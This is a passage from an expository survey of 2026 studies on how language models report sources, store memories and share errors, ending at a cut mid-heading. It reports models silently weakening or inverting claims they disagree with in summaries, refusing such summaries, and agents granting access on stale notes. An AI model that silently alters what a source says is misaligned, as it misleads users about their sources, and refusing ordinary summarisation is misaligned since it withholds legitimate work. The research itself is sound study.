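To follow such rules, a model needs some grasp of the difference between saying a sentence and endorsing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without someone knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it, and the rest of the sentence contradicts that.

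The researchers wrote 200 sentences of this kind, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They told 12 models that someone called Robin had sincerely said each one, and asked whether it made sense. Eleven were open models from three families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. On the whole, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order. Rewording the sentences did not make the models more willing to accept them, so the models were not just rejecting a memorised wording.

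In another version, a teacher asks each student to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the worksheet story raised acceptance by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. A third sentence, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", was not on the worksheet, so Robin was still asserting it. Its acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

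So most of the models distinguish reading from asserting. Zheng and colleagues then asked whether they do it by working out what Robin believes. They used a theory of communication in which a listener infers a speaker's situation from the speaker's choice of words:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(speaker says the sentence | situation)

This is Bayes' theorem again, where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a speaker would never say a sentence in a certain situation, the last term is zero, and a listener who hears the sentence should rule that situation out.

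One situation involves a person who has good evidence for something she can't bring herself to believe. She may have read the inspection reports on a glass walkway and still expect it to give way. As speakers in this situation, the models would say only that the walkway is unsafe, which matches her belief rather than the evidence. As listeners, however, they treated "It is safe, but I don't believe that" as something she might say. By the formula, they should have ruled her out as the speaker. Reasoning made these mismatches between speaking and listening more common.

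In their written reasoning, the models tended to recall the paradox and apply a rule about it, which may explain their answers. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, without learning what it requires of speakers. Philosophers writing about the paradox also discuss reading aloud as an exception, so recall may partly explain the worksheet result too. Because all of these questions concerned Robin's statements, they don't show whether a model distinguishes reports from endorsements in its own writing. Philosophers still dispute whether a model can assert anything at all.

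### Summaries that change the source

A summary that drops "according to the article" makes the model appear to believe claims it may only be reporting. Models also make the opposite error of altering a source's claim because they disagree with it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) measured this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair had the same wording and structure, and each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models generally hold to be true and the other conflicted with it.

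The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. It counted as unfaithful if the model weakened the claim ("confirmed" became "alleges"), inserted a word such as "debunked", worked its own correction into the summary, recast the document as satire, refused the task, or inverted the claim. Inversion means, for example, that a document concludes that antibiotics cure colds and the summary reports a finding that they don't. Another language model did the classifying. The measure is

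FaithGap = faithful share when the claim agrees − faithful share when it conflicts

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of the documents with agreeing claims and 66.7% of those with conflicting claims, a gap of 32.3 points. Every model had a gap, and the table shows a selection.

| Model | FaithGap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, early in fine-tuning, without safety data | 3.8 |
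| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after preference training | 11.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B, finished model | 23.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B, after preference training | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B, finished model | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 |

Within each family, the larger model had the larger gap. The gap includes refusals, which any user can see, so a large gap need not mean many silent changes, although Zahraei and colleagues describe the problem as silent. On safety topics such as medical misinformation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and inverted the claim in 1.3% of cases. Tulu-3 70B, after preference training, inverted it in 46.9%. The two models have similar gaps overall, but a user of Tulu-3 70B is far more likely to come away with a false idea of what the source said.

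Preference training adjusts a model using pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Before this stage, Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarised 90.9% of the conflicting documents on safety topics and inverted 6.2%. Afterwards it faithfully summarised only 36.3%, while its use of hedges barely changed. The researchers suspect that faithful summaries of harmful claims are marked as the worse answers in these pairs, which teaches models to avoid repeating such claims. This can't fully explain the drop, since a gap of about 20 points still appeared when they removed the safety data from a training run.

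Asking for step-by-step reasoning first made some models worse. Llama-3.1 70B's gap grew to 40.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 10.3% of the conflicting documents and 42.4% of the agreeing ones, because it often treated the text as a parody or a thought experiment.

Every model's direct summaries were faithful at least 86.6% of the time on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions. A model would therefore probably summarise the caffeine article faithfully. The risk of an unfaithful summary is greatest for claims that a model confidently rejects.

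### Following a document without mentioning the conflict

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, found that models deferred to documents they had reason to doubt. The researchers selected 86 exam questions in health, economics and psychology that each of five recent models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer.

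In a multiple-choice test that included questions from two older sets, the models had to give an answer and a short justification. They mostly chose the document's answer, except on one of the older sets, where the false claims were blatant. Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict, although every prompt contained one. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so a user might never see that the model had mentioned the conflict.

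The researchers also embedded the documents in realistic requests, from updating a personal blog to drafting an official leaflet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, but was less likely to flag the conflict when it did the task. Every model was much less likely to flag a document that seemed plausible. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, whose errors users are least likely to catch on their own.

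These results are compatible with the FaithGap. Zahraei and colleagues used claims that conflict with firm beliefs, many on topics where developers train models to be careful. Luo and colleagues used subtle errors in specialist subjects, and most of their tasks required the model to use a document instead of summarising it. A model may therefore override a source in the first case and adopt its error in the second. In both cases, the user often can't tell which parts of the response came from the document and which from the model.

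### Correcting a source or reporting it neutrally

The case for neutral reporting is that the user asked what is in the document. Zahraei and colleagues give the example that software extracting information from clinical notes should record symptoms as the patient described them, even if they make no medical sense. The model may also be wrong, either because its training data is out of date or because it learned an error from many copies. For example, a model that learned the misprinted year from 70 web pages about a bridge would replace the correct year in the one document that has it.

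A model has the strongest reason to correct a claim when other people will act on the text. Someone drafting a health leaflet from a document that contains errors wants the leaflet to be accurate, so they would want the model to point out any errors it notices.

A model can report the claim as the source makes it and add a separate note that other evidence disagrees. Zahraei and colleagues count such a summary as faithful, and it meets most of what Luo and colleagues look for. Silently changing the claim has little merit under either approach. Under a rule of thumb Anthropic gives its models, influencing someone in a way the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign of manipulation, and a summary that silently reverses the source's claim seems to be a clear example.

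Notes have a drawback, though, because readers may start to treat a claim without one as approved. Suppose a model flags 25% of plausible false claims, roughly what Luo and colleagues found, and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a claim has an even chance of being true and the model doesn't flag it, the odds that it is true become 0.95 to 0.75, a probability of 56%. The lack of a flag is therefore very weak evidence that a plausible claim is true. If the model caught 95% of false claims, the probability would be 95%.

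If a program copies only the summary into a database, the correction in the note is lost unless the database has a separate field for it.

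## How does a tentative remark become a stored fact in later sessions?

A memory store keeps notes from earlier sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. A language model usually writes these notes. Each note is a very short summary, so like other summaries it can leave out who said something, when they said it or how unsure they were. In a later session, the model usually can't check the note against the original conversation.

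### From a remark to a note

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe the basic procedure in three steps. Let D be the past conversations, M the memory store, q the user's new request and R the notes retrieved for it:

M = Extract(D)
R = Retrieve(q, M)
answer = Generate(q, R)

The conversations appear only in the first line. When the model answers, it has the request and a few notes.

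Most products also rewrite notes as new ones arrive. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Mem0 compares each new fact with similar stored ones, then adds, updates or deletes entries. LangMem merges notes in the background, while A-Mem links related notes and revises the old ones.

Suppose that in March a user who buys envelopes from a firm called Harlow tells an assistant some gossip. The table shows one way the remark could become a stored fact in later sessions.

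| Step | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Someone at the trade fair said Harlow will probably deliver late in April. | Nothing |
| Extract | Harlow will deliver late in April. | The speaker and "probably" |
| Rewrite, merging with an older note | The user's envelope supplier, Harlow, delivers late. | The month, and the fact that this was a forecast |
| Retrieve, in September | The same note | Any other note showing that April's delivery came on time |
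| Reuse | I'd avoid Harlow, because it delivers late. | The fact that this came from a note |

Each step looks reasonable. Extraction software is designed to produce short statements that make sense on their own, and including "someone at the trade fair" would make a note longer without making it more useful for choosing a supplier.

The retrieval step usually ignores doubt. The software turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the request. It then ranks the notes by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a and b:

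similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two embeddings have a similarity of 1 when they point in the same direction. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) compared versions of a claim that Alice has administrator access. Versions hedged with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" had a similarity of 0.91 or 0.92 to the unhedged claim, while an equally confident paraphrase had 0.90. A search would therefore find the hedged note about as readily as the unhedged one. The embeddings did contain the hedging, since a simple classifier could identify the hedged versions perfectly, but ranking by similarity doesn't use that information.

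### A promotion that someone later revoked

A remark that was true when the user made it can also be false by the time the assistant uses it. Kwon wrote sessions in which a user mentions early on that Alice has become an administrator, then moves on to other subjects. Her access has since gone back to "viewer", the lowest of four levels. Mem0 and LangMem turned the sessions into notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then acted as an agent, a model that makes decisions or takes actions on someone's behalf. It used the notes to decide whether to grant each request for access, deny it, or escalate it to a person.

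When a session also mentioned that Alice had lost the promotion, both products updated their notes and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When a session didn't mention the loss, both products kept the promotion in their notes in all four sessions. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

LangMem's note began "Alice was promoted to admin last week". "Last week" was correct when the note was written but misleading a week later. Mem0 estimated the date as June 19, 2026, which is better, but the date of the promotion doesn't show whether anyone has checked Alice's access since. Even a person who remembered the promotion perfectly could wrongly believe Alice was still an admin if nobody told them her access had changed.

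Kwon also tested whether these products keep track of who made a remark. In all ten runs, each product stored a casual remark about a promotion without recording that a user had said it. A third store, which kept every message word for word, always preserved the speaker. The remarks contained no hedges such as "probably", so the test shows the loss of a source more clearly than the loss of doubt. Kwon nevertheless describes the result as turning hedged remarks into confident facts.

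In a small test with real hedges, another product, Zep, turned none of 12 remarks containing "probably" into unqualified facts, but it turned 11 of 12 rumours into them. It also kept the original messages alongside the new facts. The loss of hedges and attributions seems to depend partly on the extraction software's instructions. When Kwon told an extractor to keep them, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the extractor still recorded firm statements as firm.

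### Doubtful wording, named sources and warning labels

Losing the source and losing the doubt could affect a decision differently. To separate the two effects, Kwon gave five models the same false claim about Alice in different wordings, without using the memory products. The table shows the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
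|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat claim, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Flat claim, attributed to an official record | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Reportedly" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests and means that the agent granted every request the false access level would have allowed. Naming a source made almost no difference, except for Haiku when the source was a user. Wording that expressed doubt usually made a large difference, but "reportedly" made little.

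The models' written explanations suggest different reasons for this. Sonnet pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of its 19 explanations for granting access on a "reportedly" claim. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated "reportedly" as a sign of doubt, even when they repeated the word. An unhedged false claim that Alice had too little access made all three models in a further test deny every legitimate request, so the models weren't simply inclined to grant access.

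The second task was to approve expenses against an inflated budget figure. The source again made no difference, but "probably" reduced errors less than in the first task. Sonnet wrongly approved 33% of requests when the word was included and 38% when it was not.

A difference in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer government agencies to social media accounts. Schuster's models had to choose between two conflicting tables, while Kwon's agent had only one claim, so a source could matter only by making the agent doubt the note enough to escalate.

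Warning labels worked unevenly. In another set of requests, all five models wrongly granted 77% when the note had no label. Labeling the note as unverified reduced this to 18% for Sonnet but left GPT-4o-mini and Qwen at 77%. The label also made Sonnet escalate 42% of the requests it could have decided from a correct note. Very similar wording worked almost perfectly in the table above, so the exact phrasing evidently matters a lot.

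When the agents were explicitly told not to trust the note, they wrongly granted no requests, but only because they had nothing else to go on and escalated every request, even when the note was correct. Kwon then gave three of the models access to a reliable staff directory, and they decided every request correctly, whether or not the directory agreed with the note. Checking the directory counts as full verification because its information did not come from the remark.

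The directory was always right by design, so the test doesn't show what agents would do with two outdated sources. Kwon built all the scenarios by hand, usually with a few dozen requests for each condition, so the percentages don't measure how often deployed assistants make such mistakes.

### Suggestions that the user never accepted

A note can also attribute a claim to the wrong person. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant offers to accept invitations automatically whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version, but in the other asks instead how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept if the user agreed to the offer, and otherwise ask first.

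The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios and placed them in histories of 18 sessions. They ran these through two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models, and then checked the stored notes.

| Agent and model | Ignored suggestions that it stored | Of those, recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user | Share of all ignored suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
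| Hermes, Qwen3.8-Flash | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis, Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek-Flash | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek-Flash | 29% | 100% | 29% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The agents often failed to store a suggestion, but when they did, they nearly always recorded it as settled.

Turning memory on made the agents carry out ignored suggestions 4 to 14 percentage points more often. It also reduced needless requests for confirmation by 6 to 24 points, which helped users who had agreed to something.

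In one case, an assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem attributed the assistant's view to the user, recording that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four models in the test followed this supposed preference without checking, and Qwen described its choice as "per your preference".

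Some products make this error less often. In a follow-up with 40 scenarios, LangMem recorded 77% of the ignored suggestions it retained as if they were general preferences, compared with 10% for Mem0 and 2% for another product, MemOS. The measure differed slightly from the one in the table, but the range suggests that the error is avoidable.

Retrieval can return a suggestion without the user's answer even when the store contains both. In 94% of matched pairs, an independent check could determine from A-Mem's stored notes whether the user had agreed, but it could do so in none of them from the notes that A-Mem retrieved. A reply like "Perfect, make that the default" shares few words with a later message about birthday drinks, so a search by topic tends to miss it.

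Keeping the whole conversation wasn't enough either. Four models given the full history acted correctly in both versions of a scenario only 3% to 14% of the time. DeepSeek with reasoning scored 7% when given only the content of the suggestions and 73% when also told whether the user had accepted them. It was much better at using that information than at working it out, like the models that could allow for shared sources once someone had identified them.

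### True details in an unsupported note

A stored note can combine true details into a claim that the conversation doesn't support. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a public set of test conversations. Someone called Sharon Brown hopes to found a sports academy, and elsewhere the conversation describes her friends and contacts as generally supportive. The stored note describes her as already building the academy with their help.

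Probability shows what has gone wrong. Let A and B be the two details and L the link that the note adds:

P(A and B and L) = P(A and B) × P(L | A and B)

Even if both details are certain, the note is only as probable as the link between them. Evidence for each detail separately may provide little or no evidence for that link.

Liu and Zhao examined 400 notes that language models had written about conversations in two public test sets. They first checked each note against the passages the model had cited, then searched the earlier conversation for more support. The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of notes in one set and 51% in the other. The wider search found support for about 60% of those, leaving 17% of notes in the first set and 21% in the second unsupported.

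Some of the remaining notes may be sound, because the search retrieved a limited number of passages. Other language models made most of the judgments, although 96% of the judgments in a sample matched the results of a human review.

Checking notes before storing them is difficult. Three models that acted as checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method. Many sound notes also combine details from distant parts of a conversation, so a checker can't reject a note just because it does this. More detailed checks can also lead a checker to reject sound notes. When the researchers added four extra points to check, all of them true, one checker's acceptance of sound notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

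Losing a good note can do as much harm as storing a bad one. On questions that depended on a note, distorting it raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and removing it by 93 to 99.5.

Errors also accumulated as models rewrote their notes. When Gemma 4 31B wrote the notes, 8.4% gave the wrong time for an event after the first extraction, and 69.7% did after four rounds of rewriting. The share that changed how certain or complete an event was, for instance by turning a plan into a fact, rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The records and the amount of cited text also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for all of these increases.

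### Remembered beliefs as evidence

Even an accurate note can mislead a model that uses it for the wrong purpose. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user told an assistant that their school had taught them the Great Wall is visible from space. The store may record this accurately, including the source, but a model can still mistake a fact about the user's schooling for evidence about the wall.

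The researchers first put such remarks directly before factual questions, without using a memory system. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. They then tested seven memory systems on factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on anything the user had said. Without memory, DeepSeek answered 74.3% correctly and the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 49.1%. With the memory systems, DeepSeek scored between 56% and 63%, and Qwen scored between 26% and 36%. The memories in the benchmark were chosen because they were misleading, so ordinary use should cause smaller drops.

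Better search would fix only part of this. Across all the benchmark's tasks, 61% to 62% of Qwen's errors with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Outdated notes caused errors even when the system also retrieved their replacements. Qwen answered 53% of questions correctly when Mem0 retrieved only a user's current preference, but only 26% when it retrieved the old preference as well.

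Xiang and colleagues also tried two remedies on DeepSeek. Telling the model to use memories only when appropriate helped most when a remembered preference conflicted with factual evidence from earlier conversations, but lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personal preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" after an answer lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. The question gives the model no new evidence, and the misleading memory is still in its context when it reconsiders.

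### When an answer becomes the next note

Agents also save their own conclusions. A wrong note can lead to a wrong answer, and if the software saves that answer, it adds another copy of the claim to the store.

The simplest loop has a single running summary, which the model rewrites after every step:

new summary = f(old summary, last action, latest observation)

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, followed two errors through such a loop in a text-based simulation. The summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The next summary corrected the room but kept the unknown substance, and later ones still mentioned it despite repeated observations of an empty pot. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but no summary recorded that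 the pot was empty. The location also became wrong again. The researchers chose this run after looking at the results, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

An agent's actions can also be part of a loop. Suppose an agent concludes from one success that keys are always in drawers. It then searches only drawers, so its records show only keys found in drawers. If a model later draws lessons from those records, it may arrive at the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

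One study compared agents that stored rules for later tasks with agents that wrote guidance for one task and then discarded it. Both kept records of what had happened. Discarding the guidance gave a higher success rate in all four settings. The largest gain was from 26.7% to 54.7%, for Llama 4 Scout on simulated household tasks, and the smallest was from 92.7% to 96.0%. This is good evidence against keeping the rules in these settings, but it doesn't establish why they did harm. The evidence that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules is a statistical association between earlier and later ones.

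These loops don't always make a store worse. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a store of ten notes about an invented company, nine of which contained the same wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight notes at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the store. It never deleted anything.

Let n be the number of notes, f the share that are false and g the chance that the next answer is false. The expected share of false notes after that answer is

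(nf + g) / (n + 1)

This is lower than f whenever g is lower than f. For example, if nine of ten notes are false and the model gives the false answer 80% of the time, storing one more answer lowers the expected share of false notes from 90% to 89.1%. The store can therefore become more accurate on average even when most of the model's answers are wrong.

Individual runs tended to end near one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs with five small open models, 173 ended with mostly false notes, 39 ended with mostly true ones, and 8 fell in between. In each of two runs with Gemma 3 27B, the model first drew seven false notes and one true one. It then gave the true figure in one run and the false figure in the other. After 150 steps, 7% of the notes were false in the run that began with the true answer, compared with 99% in the other. Early answers have more effect because the store is still small,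 but the researchers found that this alone doesn't explain why the runs separate so soon.

The models resisted false notes better when they knew the subject. In a version with real facts, when all the retrieved notes were false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. Greater capability did not guarantee resistance, since all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, ended with mostly false notes. But a store that starts out 90% false is an extreme case. The way notes were retrieved also mattered, as choosing them by similarity instead of at random changed the share of runs that ended with mostly false notes by up to 50 percentage points.

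Corrections worked best when they came early. In one comparison, 15 of the 150 new notes were guaranteed to be true. When these came first, 20% of runs ended with mostly false notes, compared with 33% when they were evenly spaced, 40% when they came last and 47% without them. The researchers also tried saving an answer only if it agreed with the majority. In stores that began mostly false, this rule kept out the corrections, and every model ended with about 99% false notes.

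## Is agreement among several AI models independent confirmation?

Suppose a user wants to know when a local bridge opened. She asks the same question in five new chats with one assistant, then asks models from three other companies. All eight answers are 1931.

If the chats have no web search or memory store, all five apply the same parameters to the same question and differ only in the random choice of tokens. All five would answer 1931 in 95% of such trials if the model gave that year a probability of 99%, but in only 17% if it gave 70%. The match therefore suggests that 1931 was not a chance slip, and some systems use this self-consistency as a confidence score. But if the model learned the wrong year from many copies of a misprint, a sixth chat will probably repeat it.

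Models from other companies have different parameters, so checking an answer with them can reveal a mistake that only the first model makes. Their agreement is weaker evidence the more likely they were to make the same mistake.

### Condorcet's theorem

The standard argument for trusting a majority goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Voters choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is. For an odd number of voters n, the chance of a right majority is

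P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The chance rises toward 100% as n grows. If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98% of the time.

The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. On a misleading question that each voter has only a 40% chance of getting right, the majority of eleven voters is right 25% of the time.

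According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters who never communicate can still violate the independence condition if they share evidence, concepts or methods.

If each voter is still 60% accurate but all eleven take their answer from the same source on half of the questions, the majority is right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 75% = 68% of the time. With 101 voters the figure is 79%, and it can never pass 80%, because extra voters don't improve accuracy on the questions with a common source. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a similar jury theorem under more realistic conditions, showing that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

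### The effective number of opinions

A formula from survey statistics expresses this loss as a number of opinions. Suppose n models' errors each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

An average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally precise:

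m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten models at ρ = 0.5, m is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many models someone adds, m stays below 1/ρ.

The formula assumes that all the errors have the same variance and all the pairs the same correlation. It leaves out any bias the models share across all questions, which averaging can't remove. It also describes the precision of an average, which isn't the same as the accuracy of a vote. In the common-source example, the correlation between two voters is exactly 0.5, so the formula treats eleven voters as equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. But two independent voters who settled ties with a coin would be right 60% of the time, while the eleven were right 68% of the time.

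Pairwise correlation doesn't determine how often every model fails at once, either. In the same example, all eleven voters are wrong at once on 20% of the questions. If the questions instead varied smoothly in difficulty, with the same accuracy and correlation, the figure could be about 11%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this in general and compares predicted and actual rates on a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 problems.

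### Asking one model thirty times

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models, measured each error in powers of ten, and split it into three parts:

error of answer k to question j = μ + cⱼ + uⱼₖ

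The first part, μ, is the model's average error over all questions. The second, cⱼ, is the further error shared by all its answers to question j, and the third, uⱼₖ, is the error that varies from one answer to the next. Averaging repeated answers shrinks only uⱼₖ.

For the typical model, cⱼ accounted for about 91% of the variance. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging independent answers with no bias on any question would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. A model's answers to a question all scattered around the same wrong value, although they were independent in the sense that, once the researchers allowed for the model's typical answer, one answer's deviation didn't help to predict another's.

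Errors were somewhat less correlated between models than within one model. The correlation was 0.59 for single answers from two different models and 0.91 for two answers from the same model. By the formula, thirty answers from different models are worth 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10 for thirty from the same model. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around two million. That tendency explained only about 17% of the variation in cⱼ, and after the researchers removed it, the models still mostly erred in the same direction on the same questions.

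The researchers also let copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Two rounds of this cut the spread of answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so the estimates were hardly any more accurate. All 15 models were small or medium-sized and ran without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

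Two accurate models often agree just because both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025).

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If choosing wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
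| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same base architecture were more likely to give the same wrong answer. So were pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. When a Google model and a Writer model were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Consulting both would have given a user almost no protection from their errors.

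Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong options at random, an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on HELM. An answer they agree on is then right 92% of the time. That is still better than one model's 80%, but the agreed answer is nearly four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were independent.

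Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same leaderboards, adjusting for how hard each question was and how tempting each option was. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects are counted as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models.

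Forecasting has a similar complication, because some correlation between models' errors is unavoidable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. But even two ideal forecasters who both put an event at 50% would miss by the same amount in the same direction, whatever happened.

The choice of baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to the user asking about the bridge, who can't tell whether her question is one of the hard ones. If the models would have agreed on the wrong year anyway, whatever the reason, their agreement is weak evidence.

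### Nine judges and two votes

Developers often have a panel of models grade other models' work by majority vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. A check that didn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

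Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, so the measure didn't depend on the models. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall, and a finer grading on this and two similar datasets still left 66% to 87% unexplained. This makes it less likely that the models erred only on pairs that people also find hard. The labels are majority opinions, though, so an "error" on an ambiguous pair may be a defensible reading.

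Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number to 1.93, since the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why diversity can disappoint. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept. The share that both accept is

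false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, both accept 4% + 4.8% = 8.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.3 and lowering each error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.1%.

The measurements followed the same pattern. Probes read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal numbers. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it didn't fall at all. The formula also explains how better models can have more correlated errors and still be safer to combine, since they make fewer errors.

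### Why models share errors

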